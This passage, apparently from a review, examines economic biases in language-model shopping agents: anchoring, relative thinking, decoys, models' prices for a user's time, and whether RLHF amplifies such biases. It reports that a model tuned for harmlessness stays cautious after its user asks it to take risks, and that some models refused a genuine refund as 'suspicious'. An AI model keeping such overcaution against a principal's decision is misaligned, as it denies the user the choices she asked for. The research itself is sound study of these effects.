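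Even so, the test could understate or overstate anchoring. It could understate it because both versions appeared in one prompt, as in the gain-and-loss test, so a model could repeat its answer. The question is also famous, and a large model may have learned the correct answer (54 of 193 members, or 28%). The test could overstate anchoring because the prompt told the model to reach its estimate "by moving upward or downward" from the number on the wheel, so a model that stayed close to 65 may partly have been following instructions. The percentages also show how often a model gave an anchored answer, but not how far its estimates moved.

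### Anchors work best where knowledge is thin

The contrast between John's books and the United Nations suggests that anchoring depends on what the model already knows. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested this with gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The anchoring index was exactly zero for real, well-known quantities but close to 1 for quantities for invented commodities, meaning the model more or less adopted the anchor. Telling the model it was in an anchoring study made no difference. Bose notes that adopting the anchor may be rational when it is the only information available, so the result is better evidence of where a model depends on a supplied number than of bias.

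A model's confidence seems to affect its susceptibility to anchors separately from its accuracy. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) cites earlier work by two of the same researchers, which found that models can resist an anchor when they are confidently wrong, while unsure models remain susceptible even when they are accurate. If this carries over to prices, an agent should resist anchors fairly well when buying a common phone, but much less well when pricing a handmade table or a product released last week.

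Huang and colleagues compared two kinds of anchor on 11 models, asking each question 100 times per condition, or 30 times for Qwen3-235B's comparison questions. In 60 questions, the model first said whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number, such as 2,500 for the fjords in Norway, and then gave its estimate. In another 40, the prompt only opened with an irrelevant statement such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before asking for something like the weight of a pelican. These are the results for six of the models:

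| Model | Index, comparison questions | Comparison questions anchored | Slot-machine questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 48% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43% | 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning mode | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |

The slot-machine number mostly did not affect the larger models' estimates, but the comparison question still did. This difference is partly sensible, because someone who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords might have picked a plausible number. However, the two columns of percentages use different thresholds. Huang and colleagues counted a comparison question as anchored if the effect was statistically significant and the index exceeded 0.4. They counted a slot-machine question if the answer changed significantly and by more than 20% on average.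 They ignored the direction of the change, so estimates that moved away from the anchor also count.

Comparing indices across studies is even riskier. To show how much the index depends on design, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) crosses nine models with different system prompts, anchor distances, ways of presenting the anchor, questions and outlier rules, producing 2,430 versions of one anchoring test, each with its own index.

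A newer study tested the effect of a plainly irrelevant number on Jev, the decision model that returns probabilities instead of text. Imperatrice and colleagues added a line before a fixed description of a shoplifting case, saying that someone had tossed two dice and giving their sum. The average sentence implied by Jev's answers changed with the sum, even though the facts of the case stayed the same.

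### Reading the pull from probabilities

A small bias can leave a model's answer unchanged, as Jev's framing results showed, so *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) examines the probabilities behind the replies of six small open models. The prompts copy the wheel experiment. A wheel or spinner lands on a number, and the model is asked whether some percentage is higher or lower than that number, then asked for its best guess. Five questions concern the share of United Nations members that are, for example, Asian or French-speaking. Each is asked with two pairs of anchors, 10 and 65 and another pair that is also 55 points apart.

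For every whole percentage from 0 to 100, Valencia-Clavijo calculated how likely the model was to give that answer, and rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1. The expected answer is then

0 × p₀ + 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + … + 100 × p₁₀₀

and the shift is the expected answer after the high anchor minus the one after the low anchor. The table shows the shifts over the ten pairs of prompts for each model, in percentage points. The last column is the paper's own combined score, which sums over the ten pairs.

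| Model | Smallest shift | Largest shift | Average shift | Average shift ÷ 55 | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 11.6 | 35.7 | 24.3 | 0.44 | 9.83 |
| Llama-2-7B | −5.9 | 53.3 | 22.4 | 0.41 | 4.60 |
| Falcon-RW-1B | 13.2 | 29.2 | 21.4 | 0.39 | 1.32 |
| GPT-2 | 3.6 | 13.4 | 10.6 | 0.19 | 2.89 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 4.3 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 0.13 | −1.95 |
| Phi-2 | 1.5 | 12.1 | 5.6 | 0.10 | 5.89 |

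The expected answer moved towards the anchor in 58 of the 60 pairs. Llama-2-7B was the least predictable, with a shift that was slightly negative on two pairs and almost as large as the gap between the anchors on another. Valencia-Clavijo excluded the original question about African countries from these figures because the models may have memorised it. On that question, Llama-2-7B's expected answer went from 0.1% to 63%.

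The paper also measures how much the anchor contributes compared with the rest of the prompt. It divides each prompt into four parts (the scene, the number, the comparison and the final question) and runs all 16 combinations of keeping and deleting them. For each possible answer, the number's contribution is

β = average of [log-probability with the number − log-probability without it]

over the eight combinations of the other three parts. This quantity is a Banzhaf value, a measure that comes from the study of voting power. Valencia-Clavijo averages β over all 101 answers and compares the high anchor with the low one. The method traces influence to a part of the prompt, and the paper makes no claim about mechanisms inside the model.

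The two measures often give different results. GPT-Neo-125M's expected answer rose with the anchor in all ten pairs, but its average β fell in eight of them. This can happen because β, averaged over every answer from 0% to 100%, shows whether the anchor makes percentages in general more likely, not whether it makes high percentages more likely than low ones. The combined score mixes the two measures with weights for statistical significance, which is how Phi-2 ranks second despite having the smallest average shift. The shifts in expected answer are better evidence of anchoring than β or the combined score.

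These results are weak evidence about current shopping agents, though, because all six models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, and the five questions are very similar.

### When the estimate is a price

The closest 2026 tests with prices vary something other than a number. For *Does the Outfit Change the Price?*, Lee (2026) photographed a $2.43 necklace in several settings and asked AI models what it cost. One photo showed the wearer in a tailored blazer beside a wood-panelled wall, another showed her in casual clothes in a recycling yard, and a third showed the necklace lying flat with no person. The models date from July 2026, and Lee ran about ten sessions for each photo.

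| Model | Estimate, lying flat | Formal ÷ flat | Formal ÷ yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $18.90 | 3.30 | 3.32 |
| GPT-5.6 | $31.00 | 1.96 | 1.33 |
| Grok 4.5 | $33.10 | 1.87 | 1.23 |
| Kimi K3 | $45.50 | 2.28 | 3.57 |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one between Grok's estimates for the formal and yard photos. Written descriptions of the settings had a similar effect. Across six models, estimates for the formal setting were 2.2 to 3.9 times those for the yard. This effect resembles anchoring, but it may not be entirely irrational. People in expensive clothes probably do wear more expensive jewellery on average, so the setting is a cue to value, though a poor one for deciding what to pay for this necklace.

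Lee's experiment may also show coherent arbitrariness. When Claude saw the formal and yard photos in one conversation, its formal estimate was 1.48 times its yard estimate, compared with 3.32 times in separate sessions. For GPT-5.6, the ratio fell from 1.33 to 1.10. The first price may have anchored the second. Recognising the necklace would also explain the smaller gap, but when Lee asked, Claude never said that the two photos showed the same object. Lee draws no conclusion because there were only 12 such conversations for Claude, with few in each order.

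*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) infers willingness to pay from models' choices between two alternatives, without having them name a price. It finds that the order of the alternatives influences even the larger models. Putting a random number before such a choice would test anchoring in a form much closer to shopping.

### Same pattern, perhaps a different cause

Psychologists have two main explanations for anchoring in people. The first is that people start from the anchor and adjust until they reach a value that seems plausible, which usually means they stop too early. The second is that considering whether a bicycle is worth $500 brings to mind facts that fit that price, such as its good brakes, and those facts then dominate the estimate.

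Insufficient adjustment is a poor explanation for anchoring in the models. Valencia-Clavijo found anchoring in the answer's probabilities, before the model had written any intermediate steps. Owusu and colleagues found it in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B when the models could reply only with the letter of one of nine options. Some form of adjustment might still happen inside the network, but neither experiment shows it.

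Selective recall is a better explanation, since it accounts for why anchors matter most when a model has little firm knowledge about the question. It has more trouble explaining a result from Owusu and colleagues, who put a slot-machine number before each question without asking for any comparison. The answers still moved towards that number in all four models they tested. A simpler explanation is that numbers near each other in ordinary text are usually related, so a model trained to predict text learns to give weight to any recent number. Suri and colleagues similarly suggest that patterns in language may produce the effect in models, and perhaps partly in people too.

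Two studies traced anchoring inside language models by swapping internal values between runs with and without an anchor, or by estimating the effect of such swaps. In Llama-3.1-8B, Huang and colleagues found that the anchor's words mattered only before the middle layers, but they tested just ten questions. Owusu and colleagues also found the anchor's influence fairly early in Llama, but in the middle and later layers in Qwen. Within each model, high and low anchors acted through almost the same layers, with correlations above 0.99. This would be expected if the model simply gives weight to a recent number, whatever its size, but it doesn't rule out selective recall.

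The evidence so far that models and people show the same outward pattern is stronger than the evidence that it has the same cause. The probabilities a model assigns to different answers could help distinguish the explanations. If the model mostly copies the anchor, the extra probability should concentrate on that number, so a ticket number of 500 would make an answer of exactly $500 more likely. If it recalls facts that suit an expensive bicycle, answers of $450 and $550 should become more likely too.

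## Relative thinking about savings and prices

Relative thinking is the tendency to give a fixed sum less weight when it appears beside larger sums. It can lead shoppers to choose badly even when they know every price exactly, because saving $5 feels like more on a small bill than on a large one. Anchoring, by contrast, makes shoppers misjudge what something is worth.

Tversky and Kahneman published the standard example in 1981. They asked people to imagine buying a jacket for $125 and a calculator for $15. The salesman mentions that the calculator costs $10 at another branch of the store, 20 minutes' drive away. A second group read the same story with the prices swapped, so the calculator cost $125, or $120 at the other branch. In the first group, 68% said they would make the trip, compared with 29% in the second.

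Later studies found the same pattern. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2023) compares the original figures with those from Many Labs 2, a project that repeated classic psychology experiments on a large scale. Among the project's roughly 7,200 participants, 49% would drive for the saving on the cheap item and 32% for the saving on the expensive one. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) replicated the effect in a survey of 2,058 Americans, and again when they answered a second time a few weeks later.

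In the 1981 problem, both versions offer the same deal. The shopper spends $140 if she stays and $135 if she drives. Suppose an hour of her time is worth h dollars to her. Leaving out fuel and the drive back, the trip costs her h × 20/60, so she should go if

5 > h/3, which means h < 15.

The calculator's price doesn't appear in this condition, so a shopper who values her time at $10 an hour should go both times, and one who values it at $30 an hour should stay both times. Caution or a tight budget can't justify different answers either, because the trip leaves the shopper with the same amount of money in both versions. She might guess that a branch selling calculators at a third off has other bargains, but none appear in the story.

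### Weighing a saving against the range of prices

Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2019), in *A Model of Relative Thinking*, explain the pattern by the range of values the chooser has in view. They split each option into attributes, such as the product, the money and the effort. Write u₁, u₂ and so on for an option's value on each attribute, and Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on for the gap between the best and worst values on that attribute among all the options under consideration. A rational chooser maximises u₁ + u₂ + …, while a relative thinker maximises

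w(Δ₁)u₁ + w(Δ₂)u₂ + …

where the weight w depends on the range. The model assumes that w falls as the range grows, so a given dollar matters less when prices are spread more widely. It also assumes that the weight times the range, w(Δ) × Δ, rises. On a flight search, each dollar therefore feels smaller when fares run from $200 to $800 than when they run from $400 to $450, but the whole $600 gap still feels bigger than the whole $50 gap. Without this second assumption, someone who likes apples more than oranges might not take the apple when offered one or the other.

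One weighting function that Bushong and colleagues use as an example is

w(Δ) = (1 − ρ) + ρ/(Δ + ξ)

where ρ sets the strength of relative thinking (0 means none) and ξ is a positive number that stops the weight from exploding when the range is tiny. Take ρ = 0.9 and ξ = 10, purely for illustration, and a shopper to whom the trip is worth $4 of trouble. She should drive both times, since $5 is more than $4. Her options are to buy nothing, to buy here, or to drive and buy there. The range on money is then the full price of the item, and the range on effort is 4.

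| Item | Weight on money | Weighted saving | Weighted trouble of the trip | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 0.136 | 0.68 | 0.66 | Drives |
| $125 | 0.107 | 0.53 | 0.66 | Stays |

Multiplying the weight by the range gives about 2.0 for the cheap item and 13.3 for the expensive one, so the full price of the expensive item still counts for more.

Bushong and colleagues think their model covers the jacket problem, but only if people regard not buying as an option. If shoppers had to buy at one of the two stores, the range of prices would be $5 in both versions. The original question never mentions leaving without the calculator, but they conjecture that people consider it anyway. The explanation also requires people to think about one item at a time, because the jacket and calculator together cost $140 in both versions.

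On this model, an agent with firm orders to buy a particular calculator should treat the two versions alike, because it can't choose to buy nothing. An agent that is still deciding whether to buy at all should be more prone to relative thinking. This difference would be easy to test.

Bushong and colleagues also ran experiments that separate the effect of the price range from the effect of the price itself. They told one group to imagine shopping for a phone that they expected to cost between $490 and $510, on a trip they expected to take 5 to 55 minutes. Another group expected a price between $190 and $810 and a trip of 15 to 45 minutes. The researchers then told both groups that the phone cost $500 and that they had spent 30 minutes in the store, and asked whether they would fill out a 15-minute survey to save $5. As the model predicts, the first group, which had expected a narrow range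 of prices and a wide range of times, was more willing.

### Diminishing sensitivity, narrow framing and focusing

Diminishing sensitivity, the part of prospect theory that makes each further dollar matter slightly less, can also explain the jacket problem. With the exponent of 0.88 and the price counted as a loss, cutting the price from $15 to $10 is worth 15^0.88 − 10^0.88, or about 3.3. Cutting it from $125 to $120 is worth about 2.5. (The multiplier for losses would raise both by the same proportion.)

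Under diminishing sensitivity, the $5 feels small because the price is far from zero, while under relative thinking it feels small because the range of possible spending is wide. Suppose the shopper learns of a third branch, 50 minutes away, where she would save $11. This widens the range of travel times but not the range of spending, which already runs from nothing to the full price. Relative thinking therefore predicts that the 20-minute trip will look more attractive than before. Diminishing sensitivity gives no reason to expect this, since the $5 saving and the 20-minute trip are unchanged.

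Bini and colleagues classify the jacket problem as narrow framing, which means judging one choice in isolation. A shopper who thinks only about the calculator is framing narrowly, and the model of Bushong and colleagues requires this. But narrow framing can't produce the error alone. If she ignored the jacket completely and put a fixed dollar value on her time, she would compare $5 with 20 minutes in both versions and give the same answer.

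Focusing theories make the opposite prediction from relative thinking. In a 2013 model by Botond Kőszegi and Adam Szeidl, a wide range on an attribute attracts attention, so the attribute gets more weight. Bushong and colleagues compare the predictions using three jobs:

| Job | Salary | Days off |
|---|---|---|
| X | $100,000 | 199 |
| Y | $110,000 | 189 |
| Z | $120,000 | 119 |

To someone who values a day off at $1,000, X and Y are equally good and Z is much worse. Adding Z doubles the salary range from $10,000 to $20,000 but multiplies the range of days off by eight. A relative thinker then cares less about days off and picks Y, while someone who follows the focusing model cares more about them and picks X.

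Bushong and colleagues say that laboratory evidence on choices with two attributes favours relative thinking, but they suggest that focusing may matter more when there are many attributes. This makes an agent's errors harder to predict, because a typical shop page lists price, rating, delivery time, brand, size and more.

### The decoy effect

Choices can also depend on what else is on offer. In the decoy effect, adding a third option that is plainly worse than one of the original two, called the target, shifts choices towards the target. In the classic version, the decoy is worse than the target on some attribute and better on none, but it beats the other option on something. A rational chooser who knows what she wants would ignore the decoy, since she would never pick it and it doesn't change the other two options.

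Relative thinking can produce this effect. Suppose a woman has decided to buy one of two frying pans, priced at $38 and $55, and the better quality of the $55 pan is worth exactly $17 to her, so she is indifferent between them. The shop then adds a $75 pan whose quality lies between the two. The range of prices grows from $17 to $37, while the range of quality stays at $17. With the same weighting function as before, the $55 pan's extra cost now has a weighted value of 17 × w(37), or about 2.03. Its extra quality has a weighted value of 17 × w(17), or about 2.27, which is larger, so she buys the $55 pan.

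The width of a range might also be informative, since a shopper who doesn't know how much a feature matters may reasonably guess from the products on offer. Bushong and colleagues accept that such inferences play a part, but they point to lottery experiments in which people responded to the range even though they could see the chances and prizes. They are less convinced that decoys matter much outside the laboratory.

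### Opposite results on the jacket problem

Few studies have directly tested relative thinking in language models, far fewer than have tested framing or anchoring. Two of them got clear results on the jacket problem, but those results conflict. Both studies used models released between 2022 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about the agents that shop for people now.

Bini and colleagues put both versions of the problem in one prompt, as in their gain-and-loss test. They cut the drive from 20 minutes to 5 to allow for inflation since 1981, which raises the break-even value of an hour from $15 to $60. The four large models replied as follows:

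| Model | Human-like | Rational | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81% | 19% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A human-like reply here means driving for the cheap item but not for the expensive one. Claude's result is harder to interpret because two yes-or-no questions allow four pairs of answers, and the percentages don't show which pair Claude gave. If the researchers counted both consistent pairs (driving for both items or for neither) as rational, Claude must have driven only for the expensive item, which would be very odd. If they accepted just one consistent pair, as they did for the gain-and-loss question, Claude may have given the other one every time. That seems likelier, and in that case Claude, whose answers were classed as "other", was the only one of the four models that always acted as if its user's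 time had a single price.

The human-like label is also less certain for this question than for most. Tversky and Kahneman gave the two versions to different people, so the pair of answers labeled human-like combines the majority answers of two groups. In Many Labs 2, most people in both groups would not have made the trip, which would make refusing both trips the typical human answer.

Park and colleagues tested text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, and found no sign of the human pattern. They showed the model one version at a time, 520 times each, and it chose the trip every time. Reversing the order of the answer options made almost no difference. The team had planned a statistical comparison but couldn't carry it out because the answers didn't vary. They call this uniformity the "correct answer" effect, because the model answers a matter of taste as if it had one right answer. The effect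 appeared in six of the 14 experiments they ran.

Identical answers to both versions give a bias score of zero, which is what a fixed dollar value for time would produce. But they don't rule out relative thinking, because the trip may have been attractive enough that the model chose it even while giving less weight to the saving on the expensive item. A more sensitive test would offer savings of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and find the smallest saving for which the model chooses to drive in each version. A relative thinker would need a larger saving on the expensive item.

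The model's uniform answers may not reflect any judgement about the offer either. In the same study, text-davinci-003 described itself as conservative in 99.6% of runs, but as liberal in 99.3% when the options were reversed. Its answer about the trip stayed the same when the options were reordered, so their position doesn't explain it, but a general tendency to accept discounts might.

Several differences between the two studies could explain the disagreement. Bini and colleagues used newer models and a shorter drive, and they asked for a confidence score and a short explanation after each choice. Most importantly, they put both versions in the same prompt. This could make it clearer that the saving is the same, but it also puts the two percentages next to each other and makes the famous problem easier to recognise. By the second version, a model has already explained its first answer, perhaps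 with the reason that the calculator is a third cheaper. Park and colleagues' separate prompts are closer to both the original experiment and real shopping. Giving GPT-4 one version at a time would show how much the shared prompt matters.

In newer work, Toubia and colleagues build "digital twins", language models that simulate particular survey participants, and run them through the same experiments as the people. A twin of someone who thinks in percentages should do so too, so a human-like answer counts as a success and isn't evidence of how the model would spend money as an agent.

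### Judging an option by its rivals

An agent that buys regularly can learn from past results, such as what it paid at several shops. *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) tested whether models judge such results by their size or by comparison with the other results that appeared alongside them.

The task used eight slot machines in four fixed pairs, with average payouts of $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. Individual payouts varied only slightly. The model chose from each pair five times and saw what both machines paid each time. It then chose between machines from all possible pairings, with the full list of earlier payouts still in the prompt. The revealing choices are between the better machine of one pair and the worse machine of a higher-paying pair. For example, the $21 machine pays more than the $18 machine, even though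 the $21 machine was the worse of its original pair and the $18 machine was the better of its own.

The researchers ran the task 30 times per model and varied the prompt. These are the shares of runs in which the model chose the machine that paid more:

| Prompt | GPT-4-Turbo, $21 v $18 | GPT-4-Turbo, $33 v $18 | Llama-2-70B, $21 v $18 | Llama-2-70B, $33 v $18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17% | 90% | 50% | 87% |
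| Payouts explicitly compared | 3% | 63% | 13% | 20% |
| Rate feelings about each machine first | 30% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Estimate each machine's payout first | 97% | 100% | 80% | 97% |
| Each payout on a separate line, no round numbers | 87% | 100% | 50% | 87% |

With the standard prompt, GPT-4-Turbo usually preferred the winner of the poorer pair when the difference was $3, but not when it was $15. Llama-2-70B showed no significant bias. Both models became strongly biased when the list of payouts included comparisons, such as one machine having paid 4 dollars more than the other. With these comparisons, Llama preferred the $18 machine to the $33 one in 24 of 30 runs.

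Asking the models to estimate the payouts before choosing removed the bias. Asking them instead to rate their feelings about the machines from 1 to 7 made little difference, and the ratings themselves favoured machines that had beaten their partners. The models evidently could work out which machine paid more, but GPT-4-Turbo didn't do so reliably in the standard version, where it had to choose without explaining. Habit can't explain GPT-4-Turbo's choices, because the prompt never recorded which machines it had picked before.

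Later that year, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, extended the work to five tasks and four models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama-2-70B and Mixtral 8x7B. They measured how often each model chose the option that had done better against its original partners, and compared this with the rate for an ideal chooser. An ideal chooser also picks such options often, because many of them pay more. The models significantly exceeded the ideal rate in two tasks with the standard prompt and in four with explicit comparisons. In the task with the eight machines, the ideal rate was 62.5%, and the models averaged 72% with the standard prompt and 93% with comparisons.

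The comparisons raised accuracy within the original pairs from 74.6% to 81.5% but lowered it in the later test from 77.1% to 73.4%. A note that one shop was $4 cheaper than another is useful to an agent choosing between those two shops again, although it can mislead the agent when a third shop is added.

Hayes and colleagues also fitted a simple learning rule to the choices, in which the felt value of a payout is

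v = (1 − ω) × absolute value + ω × relative value.

The absolute value is the payout's position between the lowest and highest payouts seen so far in the whole task, and the relative value is its position between the lowest and highest in that round. The average ω was 0.13 with the standard prompt and 0.26 with comparisons, so the models' choices still mostly followed absolute payouts.

The follow-up includes a base model, Gemma-7B, which chose the relatively better machines 61% of the time with the standard prompt and 91% with comparisons. The ideal is 62.5%, so only the second figure is clearly too high. Comparisons also raised the share of units in the model's final layer whose activity tracked relative value from 3% to 72%, and lowered the share tracking absolute value from 19% to 2%. Learning to predict text can therefore be enough to produce the bias, at least when the prompt states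 which machine did better.

### The price of a user's time

The jacket problem assumes that the shopper has a price for her time. An agent acting for her needs one too, and Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, measured what six models would charge. The model managed a user's appointments, and the user had just arrived at one and had nothing else planned that day. A message offered a partial refund for waiting, and the model had to accept or decline for the user. The researchers varied the refund from €0.10 to €1,000 and estimated the amount at which the model would accept half the time. These are the prices for an hour:

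| Model | Standard prompt | User writes in the first person | Model reasons before answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €1.19 | under €0.10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €0.92 | €0.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | €1.82 | €4.41 | €1.51 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €2.49 | €3.23 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.93 | €0.55 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €6.74 | €10.50 |

The price of the same hour differed by a factor of 55 between models, and for most models it also changed with the wording. GPT-4o's price was almost three times DeepSeek-V3's in the standard version, but DeepSeek's was higher when the user wrote in the first person. Llama's price also varied by language, from €0.96 in English to €6.14 in French and over €1,000 in Chinese.

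Some of this variation could be reasonable. In the first-person version, the user asks for help with a decision instead of leaving it to the model, and an hour's delay may matter more before a medical appointment than before a haircut. But other results don't fit any sensible price for waiting. Llama's minimum for a one-hour wait was €0.96, yet it accepted about €1 for waits of up to five hours, though four more hours should be worth more than a few cents. DeepSeek tended to turn down refunds of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 while accepting other amounts. Some models refused €1,000 for waiting zero minutes. When asked why, models often answered that such an offer was suspicious. That would be a fair concern about a real message, but the scenario described the offer as genuine.

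All six standard prices are below $15 an hour, the price at which the trip in the original jacket problem breaks even. If the models applied these prices to driving, they would make the trip for both items, as text-davinci-003 did. They would look consistent on that test, but they would badly undervalue the time of a user who considers an hour worth $30.

Cedro and colleagues didn't state what the appointment cost, so their results show unstable prices for time but not relative thinking. Adding that cost would let the experiment test for relative thinking directly. If a model requires a larger refund for the same hour when the appointment costs €125 than when it costs €15, it is valuing the user's time more only because the bill is bigger.

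## Does training on human feedback strengthen the biases?

Developers use RLHF to make models more useful to people, but it could also make them err more like people. The argument has three premises:

1. The people who rate a model's answers share the usual human biases.
2. They prefer answers that match the choices they would make themselves.
3. RLHF trains the model towards the answers that raters prefer.

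If all three are true, RLHF should make a model more biased than its base model. Bini and colleagues suggest something similar to explain why the newer models in their study looked more human. The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Several studies compare models before and after tuning, but only one of those comparisons comes close to separating RLHF from the other stages of training, and it involves two OpenAI models from 2022.

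### How RLHF turns a majority into a rule

That RLHF rewards what raters prefer is the safest of the three premises, because it describes how the method works. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score r, by assuming that

P(rater prefers answer A to answer B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β[r(A) − r(B)]))

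where β stands for how reliably raters pick the better answer. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Developers usually give β one fixed value, as Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, point out, and this treats every mistake by a rater as random noise. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many ratings. A bias that most raters share does not, so the reward model learns it as if it were a real preference.

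The formula implies that training can make a model more biased than its raters, a possibility missing from the argument. In the disease problem, 72% of people chose the certain option under gain wording and 22% under loss wording. If raters prefer the answers they would give themselves and β is 1, the certain option scores 0.94 more than the risky one under gain wording and 1.27 less under loss wording. A model that always gives the highest-scoring answer would then choose the certain option every time under gain wording and never under loss wording. The gap between the wordings would be 100 percentage points, twice the gap among the people who trained it.

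Training on human feedback can also weaken the bias in the jacket problem. In Many Labs 2, 49% of people would drive to save $5 on the cheap item and 32% on the expensive one. In each version, most raters from that group would stay put, so staying would score higher, and a model trained on their ratings would lose the bias completely. With the participants from 1981, of whom 68% and 29% would drive, the same training would push the bias to its maximum. Real RLHF is less extreme, because developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from where it started. Even if all three premises are true, then, the conclusion doesn't follow for every bias. RLHF should strengthen a bias when most raters change their choice with the wording, and may weaken it when only a minority do.

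Horter and colleagues found that training on mostly biased ratings can make a model much more biased. They paired an unbiased answer with a biased one for each of about 29,000 test questions covering 29 biases, and simulated biased raters by marking the biased answer as better in three comparisons out of four. After standard reward training on these ratings, the share of unbiased answers from the base model Mistral-7B fell from 42.4% to 1.8%. When the simulated raters split evenly, the share rose slightly, to 47.9%.

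Preference training can also give a model an overall attitude to risk. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, used a formula to generate choices between lotteries, then trained six small models to prefer the same options. They used direct preference optimisation, a simpler relative of RLHF that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. One of the formulas was prospect theory, with the usual loss multiplier of 2.25. On new lotteries, the trained models matched its choices 85% to 93% of the time. A perfect copy of the formula would have matched only 95%, because the choices included some randomness. The method worked about as well for logarithmic utility, which breaks no rule of rationality.

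This kind of training therefore passes on whatever preferences the ratings contain. But the researchers made up the ratings in both experiments, so neither experiment shows that real ratings contain the biases.

### Did raters ever judge economic choices?

The premise that raters prefer answers matching their own choices is harder to defend. Someone who would take a sure $500 over a coin flip for $1,000 might still give a higher rating to an answer showing that both are worth $500 on average. Raters judge the explanation along with the choice, and they may want a machine to be more careful than they are. Horter and colleagues cite earlier work in which people sometimes preferred a machine to follow the intention behind an instruction rather than its exact wording.

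Raters may also have seen very few economic choices. Companies have released some collections of ratings, such as Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, but generally not the full data behind their commercial models. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that the data for instruction tuning and human feedback may contain questions like those in their tests, but they didn't have OpenAI's data to check. If raters mostly compared emails, recipes and code, any bias about gambles or prices would have to spread from ratings on other subjects.

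Training on one subject can change a model's behaviour on another. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, trained an open Mistral 7B model on about 180 pairs of questions and answers meant to teach it to be harmless, helpful and honest. In one, a user asks how to make a bomb and the model declines. Before this training, the model usually described itself as a risk-neutral investor. Afterwards it called itself risk-averse 98% of the time. It also put less money into a simulated gamble, and instructions to take more risk did not easily reverse the change.

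This is weak evidence about RLHF, since the training used ready-made good answers rather than human ratings. With so few examples, the model may mainly have learned to sound cautious. Risk aversion also isn't a bias in itself. In the gamble, the model had $10 and could invest any part of it, with equal chances of doubling that part or losing it. The average gain is zero, so a risk-averse chooser should invest nothing and a risk-neutral one has no reason to prefer any amount. Ouyang and colleagues also gave this gamble to 30 existing models, whose average investments ranged from $0.71 to the full $10. The chat version of Llama 2 70B invested the least, which put it closest to the expected-utility optimum of zero for a risk-averse investor. The worrying result for a principal is that a model trained to be harmless may stay cautious after she has told it to take risks.

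### The same models before and after tuning

The most direct evidence comes from *Instructed to Bias*, in which Itzhak and colleagues gave the same problems to base models and their tuned versions. One of their tests measures the certainty effect, the tendency to give an outcome extra weight because it is certain. The choice in this test is between prizes of $4,000 and $3,000. The $3,000 prize is the target, and it is certain only in the treatment version.

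The certainty test used 840 prompts with varying prizes and wordings. For the decoy effect, the team wrote more than 5,000 prompts about frying pans, phones, cars and real estate, using prices from American shopping sites. Each decoy had a worse price, a lower quality rating or both. The target was the more expensive of the two original products in some prompts and the cheaper one in others.

| Model | Training | Certainty effect | Decoy effect, expensive target | Decoy effect, cheap target |
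|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaVinci | Base | 0.00 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| DaVinci-002 | Instruction tuning | 0.24 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| DaVinci-003 | Instruction tuning and RLHF | 0.67 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| Mistral-7B | Base | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Instruction tuning | 0.29 | 0.24 | −0.03 |
| T5 | Base | 0.09 | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5 | Instruction tuning | 0.17 | −0.18 | 0.20 |

The certainty effect was stronger after tuning in all three families, although the difference between T5 and Flan-T5 is not statistically significant. Only the step from DaVinci-002 to DaVinci-003 (the model that accepted every trip in the jacket problem) adds RLHF. The Mistral and T5 results are evidence about instruction tuning alone. Between the two DaVinci models, the score rose from 0.24 to 0.67, and Itzhak and colleagues conclude that RLHF can amplify biases. But this result comes from one pair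 of models whose training OpenAI never fully described, so other changes between the two versions could have contributed.

The decoy results are mixed. DaVinci almost always chose the last option listed, and its negative scores reflect that habit. Part of the apparent rise in the two later versions' scores probably comes from losing it. DaVinci-003 scored close to zero on both decoy tests. When the target was the cheaper property, decoys affected DaVinci-003 more when the two original prices were further apart.

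Flan-T5 has the lowest score in the table for a different reason. It chose the more expensive of two products nearly every time, so a decoy couldn't make that choice more common. When the researchers added an even more expensive decoy, the model sometimes bought it, so the negative score doesn't mean the user is better off.

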